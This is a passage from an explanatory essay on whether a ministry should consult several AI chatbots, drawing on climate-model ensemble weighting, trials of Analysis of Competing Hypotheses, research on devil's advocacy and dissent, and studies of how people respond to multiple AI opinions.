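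The test would need to compare the panel with a single model asked the same number of times, because several answers nearly always contain more than one answer does. Suppose three vendors' chatbots each list ten relevant considerations, and together they list 16, six more than any one of them listed alone. If the best of the three lists 15 when asked three times in different roles, the other two vendors have added only one. That one could still be important, such as the nurses' childcare, so the judges should also record whether each new item would have changed the options put to the minister.

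## What climate science learned from ensembles of related models

Since 1995, climate scientists have run the same experiments on models from research centres around the world. They found that many of these models closely resemble each other. They have tried several ways to correct for this, and the corrections have measurably changed estimates of future warming.

### How a climate model is built

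A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Most models use much the same equations for these movements because the physics is well established. But a cell is often about 100 kilometres wide, far wider than a cloud, so the model can't simulate clouds directly. Its developers instead write a simplified rule, which might estimate a cell's cloud cover from its temperature and humidity.

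Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues note in *Climate simulations* (2022) that each model makes different assumptions about small-scale processes such as cloud formation. Choosing one cloud rule over another is a *structural choice* that can greatly change the forecast. Low clouds reflect sunlight, so a model in which they thin out as the planet warms will predict more warming than one in which they persist.

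Each rule also contains numbers that developers can adjust, such as the humidity at which clouds form. Researchers can therefore build an *ensemble*, or set of simulations, in three ways:

| Type of ensemble | What varies | Rough equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-condition | The starting state of one model | Asking the same chatbot again |
| Perturbed-physics | The numbers inside one model's rules | Changing the chatbot's settings |
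| Multi-model | The rules themselves | Asking a different model |

Running one model 50 times shows how much the weather varies by chance, but all 50 runs use the same rule for clouds. Researchers need other models to find out how much that rule matters.

Climate scientists get their ensembles from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which sets common experiments and accepts results from any centre that follows its guidelines. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, report that the fifth round had about 40 named models and the sixth has more than 60. Some centres submitted several versions of one model under different names. Researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity", because nobody chose the models to represent the range of reasonable ways to simulate the climate. A ministry that consults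 whichever chatbots are on the market is also using an ensemble of opportunity.

### How researchers found the families

According to *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, a review by Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), the two main ways to look for related models are to trace their development and to compare their outputs.

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, compared how temperature or rainfall varied across places and times in each model's output, then used a clustering program to group similar models into a family tree. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models with versions of the same atmospheric component. The method needs no access to the code, so researchers could adapt it to chatbots whose developers keep the details secret.

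In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how many independent models there were among 24 from CMIP's third round, a number that a family tree doesn't show. They compared each model's simulation of the late twentieth century with observations and mapped its errors for 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and cloud cover. All the models shared part of the error. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation between a model's error map and the average error map ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

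Pennell and Reichler removed this common part and estimated how many independent models the remaining errors represented. One method gave 7.5 and another gave 9. When they left the common error in, the first method gave only three to four. The effective-number formula for averages gives even lower figures, because it measures how much averaging helps, while their first method counts distinct patterns of error. If every pair of 24 models had errors with a correlation of 0.5, their first method would give 3.6 models and the formula 1.9.

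Extra climate models added little information. Twelve of the 24 models carried about 75% of the information, and a 25th would have added 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent. Pennell and Reichler removed six models that had a close relative from the same centre or with shared code. This raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so most of the similarity must have had another cause. They suggest that models from different centres use similar grids, numerical methods and rules for small-scale processes. Removing the second chatbot from each vendor may likewise do little to make a panel more diverse.

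Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, used published descriptions to trace the code history of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and found 12 main families. Stanley (2023), in *Family trees clarify relationships among climate models*, explains that Kuma and colleagues concentrated on the atmosphere because the treatment of clouds is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how strongly the planet will warm. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a Canadian research centre, the three largest families account for about 70% of the models in the sixth round of CMIP, up from 52% in the fifth.

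Models that share code don't always produce similar results. Six models descended from one built at Britain's Hadley Centre all respond strongly to carbon dioxide. But the two largest families contain models with weak, medium and strong responses, partly because each team adjusts the parameters in the code it borrows. Ancestry may also matter more for some results than for others. *Assessment of Abrupt Shifts in CMIP6 Models using Edge Detection* (2024) compared how many parts of the climate system, such as Arctic winter sea ice, changed abruptly in each model, and found no significant difference between families. However, most families have few members, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

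Model names can be a poor guide to which models produce similar results. Merrifield and colleagues grouped models by comparing their maps of average temperature and air pressure over 101 years. One family contained five models from Britain, South Korea and Australia, all with the same British atmospheric component. Two Japanese models also shared an atmospheric component, but the researchers counted them separately because their outputs differed so much. The 37 models from the sixth round fell into 19 groups, while the 29 from the fifth fell into 20. The newer collection therefore had more models but no more independent ones, though the exact count depends on a cut-off that the researchers acknowledge is subjective.

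### Four ways to treat related models

Researchers usually compare models by their *climate sensitivity*, the long-term warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. For the sixth round, the table shows how four approaches affect either this figure or the warming expected by the end of the century.

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote per model | Median sensitivity of 3.87 °C |
| One vote per family | Median sensitivity of 3.44 °C |
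| Weights for performance and independence | 3.7 °C of further warming by 2081–2100 under high emissions, compared with 4.1 °C unweighted |
| Selection for spread | A small set of contrasting models, with no single best estimate |

The traditional way to combine climate models is to give each one equal weight. This is simple, and nobody has to judge which models are better, but a family of six related models counts six times.

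Counting each model family only once corrects this. Merrifield and colleagues kept every model that had no close relatives, drew one model at random from each of the seven families, and calculated the median sensitivity. They repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the results. The median fell by 0.43 °C because the larger families contained many high-sensitivity models. In the fifth round, the same procedure lowered it by only 0.11 °C. Near-copies distort an average much less when their values are spread evenly than when most are high or most are low. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium reports that weighting by code family lowers the sixth round's average sensitivity by about 0.25 °C.

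**Weighting** takes accuracy into account as well. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, give model *i* this weight:

weight = exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + sum over other models j of exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations and Sᵢⱼ is its distance from model *j*. The constant σ_D sets how quickly the weight falls with error, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar. Suppose a model has one exact copy and no other close relatives. Its distance from the copy is zero, so the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2 and each of the two gets half the usual weight. Because of the numerator, a model whose distance from observations equals σ_D gets 37% of the weight of a perfect one, and a model at twice that distance gets less than 2%.

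This method could penalize models for being accurate. As models improve, their results should move closer to the real climate and therefore to each other, and a calculation based only on the distances between models could wrongly count this similarity as copying. Brunner and colleagues reduce the risk by using different measurements for the independence and performance parts of the formula. They use maps of average temperature and pressure for independence, and the warming trend, year-to-year variability and regional patterns for performance.

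They tested the weights by treating older models, one at a time, as if each were the real world. Weighting improved the forecast of that model's future by about 17% on average, but a test in which one model stands in for reality can't expose a mistake that all the models share. Reifen and Toumi (2009), in *Climate projections*, had already found no evidence that any subset of models predicted significantly better than the full set. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a later study in which choosing models by performance alone sometimes gave a worse average than choosing them at random. Researchers still publish new weighting methods, such as the one in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026).

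**Selection for spread** helps planners test a plan against different possible futures. Someone planning a region's water supply may only have the computing power to use three to five models, and wants to know whether the plan would survive both a hot, dry future and a cool, wet one. The most accurate models may be nearly identical, and the most extreme ones may be unrealistic. Merrifield and colleagues built a program that scores possible sets of models on independence, performance and spread, then finds the best set based on how much the user wants each to count.

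This approach may suit the school-closure decision better than a weighted average. The minister needs a policy that works tolerably in both a mild and a severe outbreak. She can look for one without first agreeing on weights, for example by comparing how much she would regret each choice in each case. But different priorities select different models, so an official could adjust the priorities until the selected models suit him.

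### The models that ran too hot

In the sixth round, 27% of the models had a higher climate sensitivity than any model in the fifth. The newer models treated ice, water and clouds in more detail, but this did not make all of them more accurate. BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reports that the added detail appears to have raised some of their estimates.

Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), by Hausfather and his co-authors, explains how other scientists noticed the problem. Many of the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble with that too. A 2020 review by Sherwood and colleagues combined historical observations, evidence from the distant past and the physics of individual processes. It put the likely range of sensitivity at 2.6 to 4.1 °C, while 18% of the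 new models were above 5 °C.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had mostly given each model an equal vote in earlier reports. For its 2021 report, it replaced the raw average of global temperature with what it called "assessed warming", in three steps:

1. It took three studies that had weighted the models by their agreement with observed temperatures, and averaged the results.
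2. It ran an *emulator*, a simple and fast climate model, tuned to the best estimate of sensitivity from all the evidence.
3. It combined the two.

The assessed figures for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the raw average, depending on future emissions. Accounting for model families could not have made the whole correction. When Merrifield and colleagues gave each family equal weight, the highest estimates barely changed, staying at about 5.4 °C, because at least two very sensitive models had no close relatives. Independent models can still be wrong, and scientists needed evidence from outside the models to identify which ones were.

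The IPCC produced assessed figures only for global temperature and sea level, so anyone studying rainfall in one region still had to work with the raw models. Carbon Brief's article recommends two ways to do this. One is to exclude models whose *transient climate response* is outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) defines this as the warming reached in the year when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The screen closely reproduces the IPCC's figures but discards 40% of the models. Some of those may simulate other things well, since projected drought risk in south-western North America, for example, depends little on a model's sensitivity.

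The other way is to keep every model and change the question. Researchers ask what each model shows when the world is 2 °C warmer, whenever that happens, rather than what it shows for 2100. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early but may still give useful information about rainfall at that temperature. If an adviser exaggerates how fast infections spread, the ministry could likewise ignore the adviser's dates and ask what would happen to staffing once admissions reached 500 a day.

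Hausfather and his co-authors want to keep the hot models, which they consider useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount ‘hot’ models*, still objected to giving these models less weight.

Hulme's objection in *Climate alone won't define future worlds* matters more for framing. Hausfather and his co-authors had written that the world at 2 °C looks largely the same however it gets there. Hulme replied that many very different worlds are possible at 2 °C, depending on economics, politics, technology and cultural values. The IPCC's methods corrected a number without changing the frame that all the models shared, because physical climate models don't simulate most of these factors and no weighting scheme can add them to the result.

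### When agreement among models is evidence

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined the conditions under which agreement among models shows that a prediction is probably right. She found that scientists usually can't establish those conditions for present-day climate models. So if 19 families of models all predict drier summers in a region, their agreement usually isn't enough to show that the prediction is probably right.

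One argument for trusting a result on which models agree resembles Orzack and Sober's. It requires good reason to think that at least one model in the set is accurate enough on the question at hand. But an ensemble of opportunity, which is made up of whatever models are available, may not include such a model. Doing well on past temperatures doesn't establish that a model will be accurate about summer rainfall in 2080.

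Another route requires less. Agreement should greatly increase confidence if it is much more likely when the prediction is true than when it is false. In terms of odds:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement if true) / P(agreement if false)

Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that closing schools would cut infections by a third. Three advisers all say that it would. If the claim is true, there is a 90% chance that they would all agree on it. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they would all agree on it if it were false might be only 1%, and her confidence should rise to about 99%. But if all three learned from the same mistaken article, that chance might be 60%, and her confidence should rise only to 60%.

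Parker's conclusion is only about how much the models' agreement adds to the support for their predictions. The predictions may still be right, and scientists may have other grounds for them. The case that carbon dioxide warms the planet, for example, also depends on laboratory physics and more than a century of measurements. Merrifield and colleagues make a similar point about near-copies of a model, whose agreement only repeats one model's prediction.

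Abramowitz and colleagues point out that good models should agree wherever observations settle how a process works, so agreement is not always suspicious. Independence matters where observations leave that uncertain, as they do for many cloud processes. The ministry's three advisers may all be right when they report the same number of hospital beds, but their agreement on how parents will behave during a closure needs more scrutiny.

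### AI climate models that learned from one record

Climate scientists have recently begun to build models that learn from data instead of calculating the physics step by step. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, November 2026) compared five of these AI models with five physical ones. The AI models had quite different designs, and one combined learned parts with conventional physics, but all five had learned from the same record, ERA5, which reconstructs past weather from observations. All ten models were given sea temperatures and simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2014.

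The AI models differed from each other much less than the physical models did. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between models was 0.73 for the AI set and 2.18 for the physical set. The AI set also produced milder extremes. Its temperature threshold for the hottest 1% of months was, on average, more than 1 °C lower than in the physical models.

Compared with ERA5, the AI models' range of temperatures was somewhat too narrow and the physical models' range was too wide, by a larger margin in the monthly data. The AI models also had smaller average errors, but they had been trained on ERA5, so the comparison favored them. Their range still looked too narrow in 2015 to 2024, which was outside their training data, though ten years of data were too few to be certain.

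Landsberg and colleagues then warmed the sea surface by 2 °C everywhere, which took the AI models beyond anything in their training data. The variance between the models roughly doubled, to 1.42, although much of the increase may come from a single model. Two AI models, one outside the main group of five, showed cooling near the surface over much of the world's land.

The AI climate models gave similar answers under familiar conditions despite their different designs, but that similarity didn't show how they would behave under new ones. A ministry using a panel of chatbots could likewise see them agree about ordinary flu seasons and wrongly conclude that it can rely on them in a pandemic unlike any before. Testing them on unfamiliar cases would be more informative. The study didn't include a mixed ensemble of AI and physical models, but one is worth trying because the two kinds of model make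 opposite errors.

### What carries over to AI advisers

The methods for finding near-copies carry over best, because they work on outputs. The ministry could give a dozen advisers the briefs from past decisions, compare the problems and options they list, and keep one adviser from each cluster. It should repeat this for different kinds of decision, since models that resemble each other on one question may differ on another. The hot-model episode also suggests looking for evidence outside the panel before changing an adviser's weight. If one adviser predicts far more infections than the rest, data from earlier outbreaks can help show whether its prediction is wrong or accounts for something the others leave out.

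Levins's argument from agreement is even weaker for chatbots than for climate models. Climate models share equations that physicists have tested for centuries, so part of what they have in common is known to be sound, but nobody can say that of the training text that chatbots share.

Tracing which models share ancestry is also harder for AI. Kuma and colleagues could trace families of climate models because modelling centres publish descriptions of them, although Abramowitz and colleagues complain that even climate scientists often lack the source code. Developers of leading chatbots disclose much less about their training data, which may matter more than their code. An official can't easily find out whether two vendors trained their models on the same articles or on each other's outputs.

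The largest difference is in what scientists can check. Climate scientists can test each model against more than a century of temperatures, and every model produces a temperature, so weights and averages have a clear meaning. The ministry can score advisers' admissions forecasts in much the same way, but not their descriptions of the problem. If it weighted advisers by the accuracy of those forecasts, adviser A's simulation might get most of the weight, and B's concern about the nurses would get almost none.

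## Whether rival analyses improve decisions, and what disagreement costs

Adviser B's concern about the nurses helps only if the minister decides better after reading it. It could also make the decision worse by delaying it or by leading her to abandon a choice that was right. Most of the evidence comes from people working with human-written analyses. For decades, intelligence agencies have taught one method of comparing explanations, and psychologists have tested it in controlled trials.

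### How Analysis of Competing Hypotheses works

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a procedure for choosing between several explanations of the same evidence. It comes from the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, and became widely known through Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to break a common habit. An analyst guesses the likeliest explanation, finds evidence that fits it and stops looking, although much of that evidence would fit other explanations equally well. The book's chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, has eight steps:

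1. List the possible explanations, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including your own assumptions and anything that should have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
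4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart, and add, merge or reword explanations where necessary.
5. Try to disprove each explanation. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that could be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion was wrong.

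Heuer thought the third step, judging how well each piece of evidence distinguishes between hypotheses, was perhaps the most important. A high temperature, for example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. In his worked example, an analyst considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements don't help, because he might promise restraint whether or not he planned to attack. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are useful evidence because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate.

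The fifth step is the most disputed. Suppose the ministry wants to know what is driving the outbreak, and an official rates each item from +2 (strongly consistent) to −2 (strongly inconsistent).

| Evidence | Schools are driving it | Workplaces are driving it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases rose a week after term began | +2 | 0 |
| Households with pupils have more cases | +2 | 0 |
| Cases fell during the half-term holiday | +2 | 0 |
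| Teachers are no sicker than other workers | −2 | 0 |
| Few people are going to the office | 0 | −1 |
| **Total of the negative ratings only** | **−2** | **−1** |

ACH counts only the negative ratings, so workplaces rank first although nothing in the table supports them. Heuer chose this rule because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a favourite theory, while a single solid fact may be enough to reject it. But one fact rarely rules out an explanation in intelligence work or in a school outbreak, and the rule then discards useful information. It also ignores how common each explanation was to begin with.

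Heuer called the table's count "only a rough ranking" and told analysts who disagreed with the result to add whatever was missing. He also suggested replacing the marks with the probability of seeing each item if the explanation were true, which would bring the method much closer to standard probability theory.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Official handbooks in the United States and Britain recommend ACH, but for years hardly anyone tested whether it worked. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training and then used the method on a test problem. The others tackled the problem however they liked and were trained afterwards.

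In the problem, four tribes make up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of a fictional region's population. A captured man has truthfully answered 12 questions, such as whether he has a job and which languages he speaks. The analysts know how common each answer is in each tribe, and have to work out which tribe he belongs to. Combining the tribes' sizes with his 12 answers, and treating the answers as independent, gives a 46% chance that he belongs to the third tribe, the Conda. The largest tribe, the Dengo, is second at 31%.

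| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the tribes' sizes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between a clue's rated and actual usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

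Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The untrained group had a smaller average error, but the difference could be due to chance. The best result for ACH is in the last row, where the trained analysts were far better at recognising which clues were useful. But this did not make their probabilities more accurate. Untrained analysts who judged the clues well also tended to make smaller errors, but there was almost no such connection among the trained analysts.

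Most of the trained analysts didn't fully follow the method. Only five of the 25 relied on the negative evidence alone, and 19 added up the evidence on both sides. So the experiment tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, and a stricter version might do better or worse. Dhami and colleagues point out that even the British defence ministry's handbook departs from Heuer's rule by having analysts score how likely each item is under each explanation and add up the scores.

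Supporters of ACH can object that real intelligence never comes as 12 neat percentages. The researchers answer that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. But it might, because a table could be most useful when there are too many conflicting reports to remember, whereas solving the tribe problem mainly takes arithmetic.

### What helped instead

The researchers then tried two corrections to the analysts' finished answers. The first makes each person's probabilities add up to 100%. If an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so the correction takes five points off each. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. The second takes the plain average of the adjusted answers, as forecasters recommend. Averaging across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its starting level, and most of the gain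 from averaging came with the first three people.

These figures are less impressive when compared with two simple guesses. Someone who gave every tribe 25% would have had an error of 0.135, lower than the typical analyst's after the first correction. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the tribes' shares of the population would have had an error of 0.095, about as good as all 50 analysts together, but would have picked the wrong tribe.

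Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, because random answers average out to about 25% each. But it did not help put the tribes in the right order, while the analysts' averages got steadily better at this as the group grew, so averaging did bring out some real knowledge. For a question with a fixed list of answers, a ministry would do better to ask three analysts and average their answers than to train one of them in ACH.

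### Later and smaller trials

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used less tidy evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, to judge whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had two informants of varying reliability and a background check that gave a result such as "likely" a street artist. Before seeing the cases, participants assigned their own numbers to these terms, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded.

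Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, trusts the first informant to be right 55% of the time and trusts the second 95% of the time. The background check and the first informant point to a street artist, and the second informant points to a gang member. The odds that the suspect is a street artist are:

(75/25) × (55/45) × (5/95) = 0.19, or a probability of 16%

Participants' own estimates implied answers that were 33 points away from 50% on average. Their actual answers, adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away, and using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made no difference to how well the answers matched the estimates. Each case also had a mirror image with the two labels swapped, so a consistent person would give matching answers to both. The answers differed by 22 points on average with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. One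 reason may be that ACH users gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant they considered no better than a coin toss still moved their scores about a third as much as a perfectly reliable one.

These participants were not intelligence analysts, and their ACH training consisted of one slide and instructions as they worked. The cases also had no right answers, so the trial measured consistency instead of accuracy.

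Other trials have mostly had similar results. Karvetski and Mandel report that Whitesmith (2019) found no benefit from ACH in reducing either confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) or the effects of the order in which information arrives. That trial tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. It was so small that it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a 2020 trial by Maegherman and colleagues, 191 law students investigated a suspect, and ACH training changed neither the evidence they looked for nor how guilty they thought he was. Only about a third of the trained students reported using the table.

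The most favourable result comes from *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), a study of only 24 people. ACH reduced confirmation bias in participants with no professional experience of analysis, but not in professionals, who had shown less bias to start with.

Structured analysis may make pooled judgments less accurate. In a further experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH, and their averaged answers were more accurate before they used it. The gap widened as the groups grew. This would be expected if ACH led people into similar mistakes, since averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

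Together, the trials are fairly good evidence that teaching ACH doesn't make probability judgements more accurate. They are much weaker evidence about framing, because they hardly tested the first step, which is thinking of possible explanations. In the tribe and graffiti problems, the researchers supplied every explanation. Dhami and colleagues cite two small studies, with 27 junior engineers, in which ACH users did not consistently think of more explanations than people using other techniques. The minister's problem is more like thinking of explanations than choosing between four tribes, because emergency childcare will not be in the table unless somebody thinks of it.

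### Opposing a plan on purpose

Business researchers have tested a different approach, in which part of a group must oppose the rest. In *devil's advocacy*, one side presents a plan and the other criticises it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the other side must also produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The ministry would be using devil's advocacy if it asked a chatbot to attack A's recommendation, and something like dialectical inquiry if it asked for a full plan that assumes closures do little to slow the outbreak.

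In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus in groups working on a business strategy problem. Groups that used either method produced better recommendations, and better assumptions behind them, than groups that sought agreement. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to accept the decision and more eager to work together again.

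*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) examined why opposition helped. Groups that used either method of opposition did significantly better than their own members had done on average, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that opposition makes better use of what individuals know. Beating the members' average is a modest standard, however, because a plain average of forecasts always does at least as well as the typical forecast in it.

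It is less clear which form of opposition is better:

- Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups working on a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups took longer to finish their plans.
- *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with business students and experienced managers who ran companies in a simulation game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus. The participants also liked it best, unlike those in earlier studies.
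- Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, summarise earlier research as showing that both methods improve on simply following an expert's plan.

These results are more encouraging than those of the ACH trials. One possible reason is that a person using ACH has to treat several explanations fairly, while these methods give the opposing case to somebody else. But the studies mostly scored written plans or simulated companies, and a plan that judges rate highly may still fail in practice.

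### Sincere and assigned dissent

A person told to disagree may be less useful than one who really disagrees. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this with identical arguments in an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants exchanged views about how much compensation someone should receive. They thought the others were real people, but the researchers had written all the others' arguments in advance. On the first ballot, two others agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some groups, a third person wanted a high amount. Some participants thought this was the person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

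Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led them to think of more reasons for the view they already held, whereas a sincere dissenter led them to consider other sides. Both made the same arguments, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about the person making them.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, counted and rated the solutions that groups produced. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose real opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that sincere disagreement stimulates other people's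 thinking in a way role-playing does not. She adds that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

These findings are consistent with the business studies, which compared assigned opposition with no opposition. Assigned dissent seems to be better than none, and sincere dissent better still. Team B had members who sincerely held the view they were asked to argue, which made its critique forceful but not accurate.

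It isn't clear which kind of dissent an AI model provides. A chatbot that an official has told to attack a plan is plainly a devil's advocate. Adviser B has no opinions, but its objection to closing schools follows from its own data and method, and nobody asked it to object. Readers might therefore take the objection more seriously, though no experiment here tested that. If the ministry labels B's report "the opposing view", officials may treat it as a formality. A label such as "estimated effects on work and schooling" would be more accurate and would give them less reason to dismiss it.

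### The Israeli unit that warned in September 2023

Israel's military intelligence has a permanent unit for challenging its own assessments, known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly that the opposite is likely. In the autumn of 2023 the prevailing view was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head challenged that view four times in the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October:

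- On 21 September he set out his argument in writing.
- On 26 September he sent a second note, and made the same case in a speech at military intelligence's annual strategic assessment.
- On 27 September he repeated it at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence.

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because the situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was showing signs of recovery. By his account, both notes went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. Israel did not prepare for a major attack, and at least 1,195 people died when Hamas attacked.

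This account comes from a letter, reported by Israel's Channel 12, that the officer wrote two months after the attack. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had given warning, though a claim about notes sent to so many people would be easy to disprove. In the argument as reported, he predicted a confrontation but not a date, a place or an invasion on that scale.

Writing in CTC Sentinel (2024), the military researcher Michel Wyss concludes that the surprise resulted from several problems together rather than a single failure. Israel's leaders were more worried about Hezbollah in Lebanon, which was better armed. They had known of a Hamas plan to invade southern Israel but dismissed it as "aspirational". Wyss also cites the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl's paradox that broad warnings are fairly easy to get but too general to act on, while specific warnings are useful but hard to get.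 The unit's notes seem to have been broad warnings.

A unit whose job is to disagree has a further difficulty, because its readers expect it to disagree. Suppose that one month in 100 is followed by a major attack. The unit issues a warning before 90% of attacks, but also in 30% of quiet months. After a warning, the chance of an attack is:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 2.9%

The warning has only a 3% chance of being right, but that is almost triple the earlier risk and could easily justify a modest precaution, such as keeping more soldiers near the border. For the general, deciding whether to believe the warning therefore matters less than deciding what is worth doing about a 3% risk. A minister could treat B's warning about hospital staffing the same way and arrange some emergency childcare before she is convinced she will need it.

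### When people see two AI opinions

Researchers have done much less to test how people respond to several AI opinions. The most relevant experiment, in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), gave people an AI recommendation and a second opinion from either another person or another AI model. People who always saw both were less likely to follow the first AI when it was wrong (over-reliance), but more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or an AI. When people could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in under-reliance.

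Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how good the first model is. For a choice between two options, if the first model is right with probability a, people reject right answers at rate u and accept wrong ones at rate o, then:

accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Suppose a second opinion lowers over-reliance from 60% to 40% but raises under-reliance from 5% to 10%.

| | First model is right 70% of the time | First model is right 90% of the time |
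|---|---|---|
| First model only | 78.5% | 89.5% |
| With a second opinion | 81.0% | 87.0% |

If a second opinion makes people trust the first model less, their decisions improve when that model is mediocre and get worse when it is very good. As models improve, such second opinions will do more harm unless they also help people tell which doubts are justified.

Several AI models that agree can sway people more than one does, even when they add no new evidence. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, while keeping the content of the conversation the same. People felt more pressure from several agents, and their opinions moved further towards the agents' position. If three chatbots learned from the same articles, a minister who sees all three recommend the same policy may become more confident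 without good reason.

Both experiments show how people respond when AI models agree or disagree about an answer. Neither gave people reports that described the problem differently, so they don't show whether a second model would help a minister notice a missing option.

### How people want disagreement handled

Disagreement between models also matters to the people a decision affects. UC San Diego's *When the Stakes are High, Do Machine Learning Models Make Fair Decisions?* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked members of the public what should happen when equally accurate models reach different conclusions about the same person, such as when one would approve a loan application and another would reject it.

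Participants objected to relying on a single model, especially when the models disagreed. Developers normally do exactly that, so applicants never learn that an equally good model would have accepted them. Participants also rejected choosing between the answers at random, which some philosophers favour because they think no applicant should lose every time because of one model's quirks.

The researchers recommend considering a wider range of models during development and having people settle disagreements, especially when the stakes are high. This supports keeping the models' answers separate more than it supports averaging them. But the study examined fairness to individuals, and people's preferences don't show which procedure makes the fewest mistakes. A loan officer who settles disagreements between two good models could easily make worse decisions than either model alone.

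### The price of a second opinion

Running another chatbot costs very little compared with a major decision. Most of the expense is the work it creates for people, such as preparing data for B's economic model, reading B's report and working out why it differs from A's.

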